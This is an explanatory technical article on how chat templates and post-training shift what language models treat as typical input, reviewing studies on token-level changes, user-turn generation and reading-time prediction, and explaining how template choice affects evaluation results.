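# How chat templates and post-training change what a language model treats as a normal input, and what this does to evaluations

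## Base models, chat templates and what a test assumes is normal

A chat template is the fixed pattern of special tokens and role labels that turns a list of messages into the single token sequence a language model reads. Developers first train a model without a template to continue ordinary text such as web pages, papers and code, and later train it on far less text to answer as a chat assistant inside the template. An input that resembles the ordinary text may look nothing like the chat training data. Researchers who test a model therefore have to decide which inputs count as normal, and many tests assume that the same inputs are normal for every model and every stage of training.

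### From base model to assistant

Language models process text as tokens, pieces cut by a program called a tokenizer. In English, a token covers three or four characters, according to *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models; the word "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". A model's vocabulary also includes special tokens, or control tokens, which don't represent words but mark structure, such as the end of a document.

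The model replaces each token with a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A token's activations therefore never depend on the tokens after it. The model uses the last layer's activation at the last position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

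A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token of text. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows two models' replies to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

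Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Papers call the result a post-trained, instruct, chat or aligned model. Post-training uses a tiny fraction of the training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, counts 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, 34 billion for a middle stage and 1.6 billion for post-training, so post-training accounts for about one token in 2,900. Its share of computation can be much larger. Lambert puts it at about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and expects such shares to grow.

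The two stages are less separate than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family whose base model was trained on instruction data and worked-out reasoning before post-training began. It also reports small trial runs that tested whether this early data should include chat tokens. When the special tokens were included, the model printed them in its own answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary characters, the score was 46.02. The score fell to 0 mostly because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers, so the drop is poor evidence of lost mathematical ability. It still led Ettinger and colleagues to remove both the template and the special tokens from the base model's data and to separate questions from answers with plain line breaks.

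*PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, describes a base model that was trained on its chat separator, a dedicated token, throughout pretraining, including in question-answering data. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "base model" how much of the later chat format a model has already been trained on.

### One question in two formats

Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the prompt-format page for that model family, uses "What is the capital of France?" as its example. The Llama 3.1 base model receives a raw prompt, which is text with no chat template around it. Here the raw prompt is a start token followed by the question, and the model continues from the question mark. The post-trained model receives a longer sequence, which the table lists in order, with the special tokens described in words.

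| Part of the sequence | What stands there | Also in the raw prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | A marker that opens the whole text | Yes |
| Role label | The word "system" between two header markers | No |
| Default system prompt | Two lines with a knowledge cutoff (December 2023) and a current date (23 July 2024) | No |
| Added system text | "You are a helpful assistant" | No |
| End-of-turn token | A marker that closes the system message | No |
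| Role label | The word "user" between two header markers | No |
| Question | "What is the capital of France?" | Yes |
| End-of-turn token | A marker that closes the user's message | No |
| Assistant header | The word "assistant" between two header markers | No |

A system prompt is text placed before the user's first message that sets the assistant's role and rules. The template that ships with Llama 3.1 adds part of this text automatically. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reprints an excerpt of the template that contains two date lines, although its only slot for input is the user's prompt. Whoever writes the system message adds the sentence about a helpful assistant.

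The end-of-turn token separates messages in the input. When the model generates this token, the software ends the reply. Llama 3.1's base models end a text with a different token. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that a prompt always ends with the last user message followed by the assistant header. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so without the header it may extend the user's message instead of replying to it.

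A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so any template text before the question, such as a date added by default, can change the activations at every word of the question. Template tokens after the question don't affect those activations, but they do change where the answer starts. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the end of the assistant header, rather than from the question mark as it would with a raw prompt. A researcher who records activations "at the last token" is therefore recording them at a different token in each format.

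Sebastian Raschka, who writes on how to train language models, distinguishes the system prompt, which is the content of a message, from the template, which determines how that content and its role become tokens. Changing the system prompt changes the instruction, while changing the template can alter the boundaries around every message. The two are easy to confuse because many templates contain their own system text. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) quotes the default in Qwen2.5, which names the model as Qwen and Alibaba Cloud as its creator. Qwen3 dropped this default, but its template can still add text. When a developer switches off step-by-step reasoning, the template inserts an empty reasoning block after the assistant header, so the reply starts as if the reasoning were already over.

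A single model may have two versions of its template. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open Swiss model family, describes a training template that writes an empty system block when a conversation has no system message. The released template fills that block with a short text naming the model and the kinds of input it handles. A researcher who sends a question without a system message through the released template therefore gives the model a different sequence than the training template would have produced. The difference may be harmless, since roughly 250,000 of the training samples refer to the Apertus identity, mostly in their system prompts, but a researcher who wants to test the model in its own format still has to choose between the two templates.

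Templates also differ between models that share a base. According to Hugging Face's guide, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from the base model Mistral-7B. Mistral's template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message and has no label for the assistant. Zephyr's gives each speaker a role marker and ends each message with an end-of-sequence token. Nothing in the base model favours either scheme. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces new control tokens and a system role. The instruction-tuned models in Google's earlier guidance had only two roles, user and model. That earlier guidance lets people who fine-tune the pretrained Gemma models themselves choose any scheme of control tokens, as long as it stays the same in training and in use.

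A model's native format is the format it was trained to receive, which is a raw prompt for a base model and the chat template for a post-trained one. Evaluators must test a post-trained model with its own template, not one from another model with the same base, and state the template version and system prompt they used.

### Three meanings of a typical input

To say that something has changed a model's behaviour, a researcher needs behaviour to compare it with. The baseline distribution is the set of inputs, or of internal activations, that a test treats as normal and measures departures from. It might be a list of benchmark questions in one format, or the activations that a model produced on a million sentences of web text. Raschka similarly notes that a prompt in a mismatched format belongs to a different distribution from the one used for fine-tuning. The model can often still answer such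 a prompt, especially a simple one, so a sensible reply does not establish that the input was normal.

Researchers usually defend a baseline by calling its inputs typical, a word with at least three meanings here. One concerns probability. A language model gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

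An input is typical in this sense if the model gives it a high probability. This is usually corrected for length, because each extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one.

Typicality may instead be defined by activations. A researcher picks a layer, collects the activations that training inputs produce there, and checks whether a new input's activations fall in the same region. An input can fail this test because of its special tokens. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose chat tokens had randomly initialised vectors that were not updated during pretraining. In the larger model, Laguna M.1, these vectors differed from those of ordinary tokens, so any text with a chat token included a vector unlike those the model had learned to process. This mismatch destabilised the next stage of training until the developers initialised each chat token's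 vector from the average of its component pieces' vectors and gave the new vectors a short warm-up.

The remaining meaning of "normal" is common in actual use, which depends on people and their software. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analyses prompts that programmers have written into code. Of these, 64% have two messages, and 96% of the two-message prompts pair a system message with a user message. Another 27% have one message, which in 70% of cases comes from the user. Multiplying these shares gives about 61% of the collection with a system message and a user message, and about 19% with only a user message, the form in which many benchmarks put their questions. People typing into a chat window may well produce a different mix.

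A post-trained model can assign low probability to an input even when the activations it produces are familiar, partly because of how the model was trained. In supervised fine-tuning, Lambert explains, developers usually mask the prompt, so the model processes the user's message but the training loss covers only the response. A post-trained model may have processed millions of user messages inside its template, which makes their activations very familiar, yet no step of that training directly raised the probability of the users' words. *Apertus 1.5* also masks the results that tools such as a weather service return, so the model conditions on them without learning to generate them. Low probability is therefore weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar to a post-trained model in any other respect.

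An input's frequency of use may not match its probability under a model or how typical its activations are. A text that repeats one sentence a hundred times becomes more predictable with each repetition, though few people would send it. Conversely, a system message followed by a question is the most common form in *Prompts in the Wild*, but its templated version would be strange to a base model with untrained chat tokens, starting at the first marker. Probability and activations also depend on the particular model, so further training can change them even if users keep sending the same prompts.

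### Three tests that depend on the choice

In the most familiar case, a researcher gives the same benchmark questions to a base model and to the post-trained model made from it, and attributes the difference in scores to post-training. If both models receive raw prompts, the post-trained model is tested outside its native format. If each receives its native format, the models differ in both weights and input, and the difference in scores reflects both. The procedure that turns a model's output or token probabilities into a score may also differ.

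A perturbation test starts from an input that the researcher assumes is normal, changes the prompt or the model's activations, and measures how far the altered run is from the unaltered one. A change to the prompt might be a typo or a rewording, and a change to the activations might be added noise or a vector copied from another run. When a post-trained model is given a raw prompt, without the chat template, both the original and the altered input are unusual for it, and the measured difference may not match the effect of the same change inside the template.

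The third case is moving a probe from a base model to a deployed one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input or answer, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A researcher may train it on a base model's activations over raw text and then apply it to the assistant that people use. Post-training has changed the weights that produce the activations, and the template has changed the input tokens. If the probe fails, the property may have vanished from the activations, the model may now represent it along a different direction, or the probe may be receiving activations from outside its baseline distribution. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the researcher has to vary the weights and the format one at a time.

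## What token probabilities show about a model's expectations

Here, a model "expects" a text if it gives that text a high probability given the preceding text. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's probability for every token of its training text, while during post-training they mostly adjust the probabilities of the assistant's replies, and only for prompts they have chosen. Researchers study the effect of post-training by comparing the probabilities that a base model and its post-trained version give each token, or by letting a model write freely from a given starting point.

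### The three training objectives

For a text of n tokens and a model with weights θ, the pretraining loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all n tokens. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the tokens that actually occur. On a page from a web forum, the question counts as much as the answer below it.

Supervised fine-tuning commonly adds a mask m, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others:

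L_SFT(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ · log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes training models on open instruction data with a loss computed only on the reply, using the user's tokens as context. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes a loss that also covers the user's words and leaves out only the template tokens. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried weighting the loss on prompt tokens between 0 and 1. When the training replies were short, weights from 0.01 to 0.5 gave the best scores on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks. A researcher who compares the probabilities of user messages across models therefore needs to know which tokens each developer included in the loss and how they were weighted.

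In reinforcement learning the model writes a reply y to a prompt x and receives a reward r(x, y). The standard objective, averaged over a set D of training prompts, is to maximise

E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over replies that π writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π moves away from π_ref. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same form covers rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks, and that practical algorithms only approximate it.

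The objective has an exact solution for each prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative with respect to each reply's probability to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. This gives log π = log π_ref + r/β + a constant, or

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update on evidence, with the reference model as the prior.

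Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. A further question earns no reward, a terse answer earns 1, and a full answer earns 2. The reference model usually continues with the question.

| Reply | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A further question | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| A terse answer | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| A full answer | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

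At β = 1, the unscaled weights are 0.60 × 1, 0.30 × 2.72 and 0.10 × 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. Halving β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference probabilities, which raises the full answer's probability to two thirds. Two replies with equal rewards would keep the ratio of their reference probabilities, and a reply with reference probability zero would stay at zero.

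This calculation doesn't use the probability of the prompt itself. Prompts outside D don't appear in any term of the objective, including the penalty. Developers compute the penalty on replies to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly keep the model close to the reference on a web page or on a benchmark question without a template. However, the same weights produce all of a model's probabilities, so training on one set of prompts also changes the probabilities of other texts. Researchers can't determine the size or direction of these changes from the formulas, so they have to measure them.

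### Where post-training changes a reply

In the best-known measurement, from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a post-trained model answer a query by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and reply so far, and checked where the chosen token ranked among the base model's candidates. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

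Over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues give slightly lower shifted shares, between 5% and 7%, for three pairs of 7B models, two built on Llama 2 and one on Mistral. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In a reply about the smallest dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" was unshifted. The differences also shrank as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth token, the post-trained model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five.

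Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches style and that knowledge comes from pretraining. In support, they gave base models a system prompt and three worked examples in an assistant's style, and the prompted models matched or beat some post-trained models on the paper's own set of 1,000 instructions. The small share of shifted tokens, which the base model ranks fourth or lower, is weaker evidence on its own than it appears. Each shifted token has a probability of at most one in four, because three others are at least as likely. A 100-token reply with seven shifted tokens therefore has a probability under the base model of at most (1/4)⁷, or one in 16,384, and the other 93 tokens lower it further. A small share of shifted tokens is thus compatible with a large change in what the model writes, although the base model might still write a different good answer.

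*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that base models are usually uncertain where post-trained models depart from them. With Llama 2 70B on school mathematics problems, about 11% of positions had no candidate token with a probability above one half, and these positions contained over 80% of the tokens that differed after post-training. Fei and colleagues then let a small post-trained model supply a word wherever a large base model was uncertain. On a task of joining the last letters of words, Gemma-2-27B alone scored 6.7% and the small model alone 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. The base model could evidently do most of the task once it was steered towards a proper attempt.

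These early studies used models that are now several generations old, and they predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines that kind of training. The team compared the trained model's full next-token distribution with the base model's at each position in the trained model's replies to competition mathematics problems. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of each distribution's KL divergence from the midpoint between them. It is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds log 2.

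With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the penalty can't be the only reason the changes are sparse. On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a reply, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and ending the reply. Individual replies varied widely, with sharp changes scattered throughout.

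The team also tested whether the few changed positions matter. When they replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices during generation, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's replies lowered accuracy to the base model's level. These results are much stronger evidence than a count of changed tokens, because they show that particular token choices affect accuracy.

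The percentages from the two studies measure different things. If a token ranks first in both models but its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.99, the position counts as unshifted by rank even though the distributions clearly diverge. The amount of change also depends on the training method. When the Qwen team applied supervised fine-tuning to the same base model, the changes were denser and occurred throughout the reply. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also reports lower KL divergence and fewer rank shifts after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and *The Imitation Game* (2026) finds the same ordering using Lin and colleagues' ranking method. The claim that post-training changes few tokens therefore describes some reinforcement learning fairly well, but is less accurate for supervised fine-tuning.

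### What a model writes in the user's place

To see which user messages a post-trained model predicts, rather than which replies, *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cut off the template just before the user's message. For Llama 3, the input was little more than the role label "user" between its two header markers. The model generated a user request, then a token that ended the message. Xu and colleagues put that request into the full template, collected the model's answer, and repeated this until they had 4 million request-answer pairs.

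The requests were varied and mostly sensible. In the set from the 70B model, more than half sought information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Base models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on this data came close to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on some tasks. Magpie is an unusual option for researchers choosing a baseline distribution because it directly samples what a particular model predicts in the user's position, without relying on prompts written by a benchmark author.

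Supervised fine-tuning shouldn't teach a model to write user messages when the loss on those messages is masked. Xu and colleagues note that the method works even for models trained with this mask, and suggest that such models retain an implicit memory of the instructions. Pretraining may also contribute, since some base models, including Olmo 3's, have already been trained on instruction data with no mask on the questions.

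Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, followed this up with models whose post-training data are public. They generated text from OLMo 2 13B and searched its fine-tuning set for the most similar example, using embeddings, which are vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together. The average best similarity was 0.857 when the input was only the start-of-text token, and 0.892 when they added the user header. The header moves the output closer to the post-training data, though the output is already fairly close with the start token alone. They also fine-tuned the 7B model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored close to a model trained on the original data on most benchmarks, but well below it on an instruction-following test (0.50 against 0.66). Barbero and colleagues suspect that the generated examples included too few of the kind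 needed for that test. If so, a sample drawn this way can underrepresent parts of the training data.

Their results for reinforcement learning are harder to explain. A model trained with it from Qwen2.5 7B reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Many of the training questions had become more probable than under the base model, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The developers did not set out to change these probabilities, and the objective has no term that rewards raising them. Barbero and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

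Samples from the user's position thus reflect what developers put into training, which may differ from what people send. They also differ between models. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal inputs with no topic. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most frequent subject was literature (9.1%), and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. A single list of "neutral" prompts would probably be closer to one family's defaults than to another's.

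Newer models do much worse at writing the user's turn when it comes after an answer. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 models answer benchmark questions and then write the next user turn. A second model judged whether that turn reacted to the answer. When the models always took the most probable token, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models never produced a real follow-up on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A typical failure was to repeat the original question. Sampling at temperature 1, which draws tokens in proportion to their probability, raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of real follow-ups on the same problems from 0% to 22%, so its most probable continuation was a poor guide to the whole distribution. With sampling, gpt-oss-120b still reached only 0.1%.

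### Predicting text that people wrote and read

Another way to test a model's probabilities is to compare them with human behaviour. People take longer over words they find hard to predict. Psycholinguists measure this unpredictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability:

h(wₜ) = −log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

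In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) used surprisals from 26 models to predict reading times in two English collections, one from eye tracking and one in which readers advanced the text themselves. They first fitted a regression on word length and frequency, then added surprisal and measured how much the fit improved. They call this improvement psychometric predictive power.

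Comparing models by this score alone would be misleading, because large neural models that predict the next word better tend to fit reading times worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) also describes worse fits for larger models and for models with more training data. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore drew a line through the base models' results to show the expected fit at each perplexity, and compared the post-trained models with it. In 32 of 34 combinations of model, measure and text collection, the post-trained model fell below the line, meaning that it predicted reading times worse than would be expected of a base model with the same perplexity.

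The results are less uniform when each post-trained model is compared with its own base. On the eye-tracking data, post-training raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 76 to 153 and lowered its predictive power from 10.33 to 8.97. It also raised Falcon 7B's perplexity, from 98 to 132, but increased its predictive power from 9.08 to 11.18. Kuribayashi and colleagues report a probability below one in ten million that 32 of the 34 results would fall below the line by chance. Their test treats the results as independent, but they come from only seven post-trained models and two collections. The stated significance is therefore too strong, although the direction of the effect is credible.

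Format may also have affected the main comparison, which gave post-trained models bare sentences. Kuribayashi and colleagues dropped the first word of each sentence because these models tended to predict an opening such as "Sure, here is my answer". Results were consistent when they repeated the test with an explicit instruction to predict the next word. Asking for grammatically simple continuations helped, but small base models still did better. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) finds a similar pattern in human ratings of how novel a metaphor is. Instruction tuning mostly weakened the correlation between surprisal and these ratings, except in Llama models on some datasets. That study also gave post-trained models no instruction, so testing them outside their usual format could explain part of the weakening.

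Post-trained models can also be worse than base models at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained on human feedback, using nine collections of text. The base models had lower perplexity on all nine, including the collections of assistant conversations, and further training on each collection did not close the gap. The gap is more surprising for chat data than for web pages, because post-training stops rewarding models for predicting web pages.

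*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for messages from real users. Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98 on them as a base model and 26 after post-training. But the two studies scored different text, and Naous and colleagues gave the post-trained models a role-play prompt chosen for its low perplexity. Their 1B base model also predicted the messages far better than the 8B one, with a perplexity of 38, which suggests that something other than model quality affected the scores. A model trained specifically to write users' messages reached 5.6. Neither study supports a general rule about whether post-training makes user messages more or less probable.

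### Whose text the models read

Lin and colleagues and the Qwen team both compared two models on text that one of them had written. This affects the result because post-trained models are unusually certain about their own output. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback gave its top-ranked token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on its own text, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, it was about as uncertain as a base model or slightly more so.

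In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured a model's expectations using entropy, the average surprisal it assigns to its own next token, here in natural-log units. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text without a template. These values are roughly equivalent to having one possible next token and six equally likely ones, respectively. Because that comparison changes both the author and the format, G. and Lindsey also had the model read replies that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. They presented the replies in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without a template. Entropy was lowest on the model's own text in every format, and placing that text in the assistant's turn lowered it further. The Llama base model showed almost no difference between authors.

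In a 32B OLMo 3 model, supervised fine-tuning produced the extra certainty about its own text only in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to the other two formats, and reinforcement learning increased it. A figure such as 77.7% unshifted positions thus describes agreement only on text the post-trained model prefers. To estimate agreement on a base model's continuation, a web page or a user's message, a researcher has to score both models on that kind of text.

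### Probability and ability

The probability a model assigns to an input is also a poor measure of how well the model handles it. A request to reverse a random 20-digit number has a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁰ under any model that treats the digits as random, yet a model may carry it out perfectly. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly found that how well a model answered users was a poor guide to how well it predicted them. Across the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6% to 96.8% with model size, but the rate of real follow-ups stayed near zero when the models wrote the next user turn using their most probable tokens.

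The probabilities a model gives its answers may not match the distribution it can describe. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick one of two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It picked the first in all 200 attempts, yet gave the right figures when asked to describe the distribution. Across the stages of OLMo 2, the average distance between requested and actual frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 after reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5, instruction tuning also increased this distance, but further pretraining, mostly on code, did not. A high probability for a token in a post-trained model therefore often reflects a settled choice of what to write, and a researcher who reads it as an estimate of how common an answer is will overstate the model's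 certainty. Researchers have to score a model's replies to find out how well it handles an unusual input, for example by comparing replies with and without the template.

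## Experiments that switch the template or system prompt on and off

The most direct way to measure a chat template's effect is to give one model the same questions with and without the template. Researchers who also run the base model in both formats can separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the template.

### The four-cell design

A four-cell design tests two sets of weights, each in two formats. Let S be whatever the researcher measures, such as accuracy or the share of replies that contain a disclaimer.

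| | Raw prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | S(base, raw) | S(base, chat) |
| Post-trained weights | S(post, raw) | S(post, chat) |

Two cells in the same column differ only in weights, and two cells in the same row differ only in format. The usual comparison, with each model in its native format, runs from the top left to the bottom right and changes both. It can be split into two steps:

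S(post, chat) − S(base, raw) = [S(post, raw) − S(base, raw)] + [S(post, chat) − S(post, raw)]

The first bracket is the effect of the weights on raw prompts, and the second is the effect of the template on the post-trained model. A researcher could also go through the other corner, by giving the base model the template and then changing the weights. Both routes have the same total, but they may divide it differently. The difference between them is the interaction:

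I = [S(post, chat) − S(post, raw)] − [S(base, chat) − S(base, raw)]

Suppose a base model scores 40 on raw prompts and 20 with the template, while the post-trained model scores 50 and 70. Post-training then adds 10 points on raw prompts and 50 with the template, and comparing each model in its native format gives a difference of 30. All three numbers are correct, but "the effect of post-training" has no single value unless I is zero. That would be surprising, since developers train only the post-trained model heavily on the template.

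Some studies compare base and instruction-tuned models only on raw text. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 base and instruction-tuned models the same unfinished stories, in which a character may not know that someone has moved an object. They compared the probabilities of the two possible locations as the next word. Larger models did better, but instruction tuning did not significantly predict accuracy. The best models reached 74.5%, against about 82.7% for people. This compares the weights fairly on raw text, but it can't show how the instruction-tuned models would do in their native format. Trott and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis in which they asked those models a question instead of giving them an unfinished sentence.

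### Predicting people's decisions in games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) report all four cells in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict human choices. The data cover 10,050 decisions: 1,788 in bargaining over a sum of money, 3,180 in a game where a seller tries to persuade a buyer, 1,182 in price negotiation, and 3,900 in two simple games that people played for ten rounds. The people played against language models or strategies derived from a language model.

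Each prompt contains the rules, the history of the game so far and the start of a data record that the model has to complete with a decision. Shapira and colleagues read off the probability of each decision word and rescaled:

p(accept) = p("accept") / [p("accept") + p("reject")]

If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its prediction is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6. Each model's score is the correlation between these predictions and what people did, coded as 1 or 0. For each pair of models and each family of games, the model with the higher correlation wins.

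| What the two models receive | Base wins per post-trained win | Share won by base models |
|---|---|---|
| Each its native format | 9.7 (213 to 22) | 91% |
| Both the raw prompt | 5.0 | 83% |
| Both the post-trained model's template | 5.3 | 84% |

With the format held constant, base models still win about five comparisons in six, so the weights alone can produce a large advantage. Shapira and colleagues go further and attribute the advantage to the weights rather than the format. Their ratios leave room for format to contribute, because the base models' lead is nearly twice as large when each model has its native format. Post-trained models appear to do better without the template, and base models appear to do worse with it. The interaction between weights and format can't be calculated from these ratios, because they count wins without measuring the size of each win.

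The 120 pairs are also not fully independent. Qwen models make up 32 of them, and the 7B Code Llama Instruct model appears in two, once against a general base model and once against one specialised in Python. It can have been made from only one of those base models, so in at least one of the two pairs the weights differ by more than post-training. The results are so lopsided that neither problem is likely to change the winner, but the reported probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ is too small because it was calculated as if the comparisons were independent.

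### Which comparisons the filters keep

The 120 model pairs and four families of games give 480 possible comparisons, and the main result uses 235 of them. Shapira and colleagues excluded a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words on average, or if both models' correlations with human decisions were below 0.3.

| Filters applied | Base wins | Post-trained wins | Ratio |
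|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Probability on decision words only | 284 | 50 | 5.7 |
| Correlation only | 241 | 27 | 8.9 |
| Both | 213 | 22 | 9.7 |

Base models win most comparisons at every threshold, but the size of their advantage depends on the filters. In the persuasion game, the correlation filter removes 13 of the 17 post-trained wins left after the first filter, but only 3 of the 35 base wins. For example, it removes the Qwen3-4B comparison, where the post-trained model's correlation was 0.28 and the base model's was 0.20. There are good reasons to ignore comparisons between two poor predictors, but the 9.7:1 ratio describes only pairs in which at least one model predicted people moderately well.

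The first filter is better justified. In the bargaining game, the base model OLMo-7B assigned almost no probability to the decision words, yet after rescaling its correlation was 0.39, against 0.08 for its post-trained partner. Without the filter, this would count as a win for the base model. But the filter also removes post-trained models that answer in some other way. All eleven Gemma pairs drop out of the persuasion game because the post-trained models, in their own template, put at most a quarter of their probability on the expected words. Format therefore affects which models a study compares as well as how they score. The three ratios for the different formats may also come from different sets of pairs, since a pair can pass the filter in one format and fail it in another.

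### Where post-trained models predict people better

The base models' advantage reverses when people make a single decision. Across 1,001 choices between two lotteries, post-trained models did better in 62 comparisons and base models in 28. On 2,416 one-round games, post-trained models led 57 to 14. In the bargaining game, post-trained models led 61 to 32 on first-round decisions, and base models led 82 to 4 on later ones. The reversal was large for Llama 3.1 8B. In bargaining, the base model's correlation was 0.45 and the post-trained model's was −0.03, while on lotteries they were 0.19 and 0.67.

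Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves models' predictions towards how people ought to play. In one-round games, human choices are fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The post-trained models' predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with that equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions. In longer games, people retaliate, bluff and build reputations, so the equilibrium predicts their choices less well.

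The reversal makes a general loss of ability an unlikely explanation, because a damaged model should do worse on every task. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. For the one-round games, the appendix lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model, which is inconsistent with a filter that requires 0.3. The lottery result therefore deserves more weight than the one-round result. However, the same-format controls cover the repeated games and not the lotteries, where each model used its native format, so the template could account for some of the post-trained models' advantage there.

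### When one cell has no usable answers

The base model with a chat template is the condition most likely to fail. If its chat tokens still have random vectors, as in the Laguna models, the template may make it produce gibberish and score near zero, regardless of what it had learned about the task.

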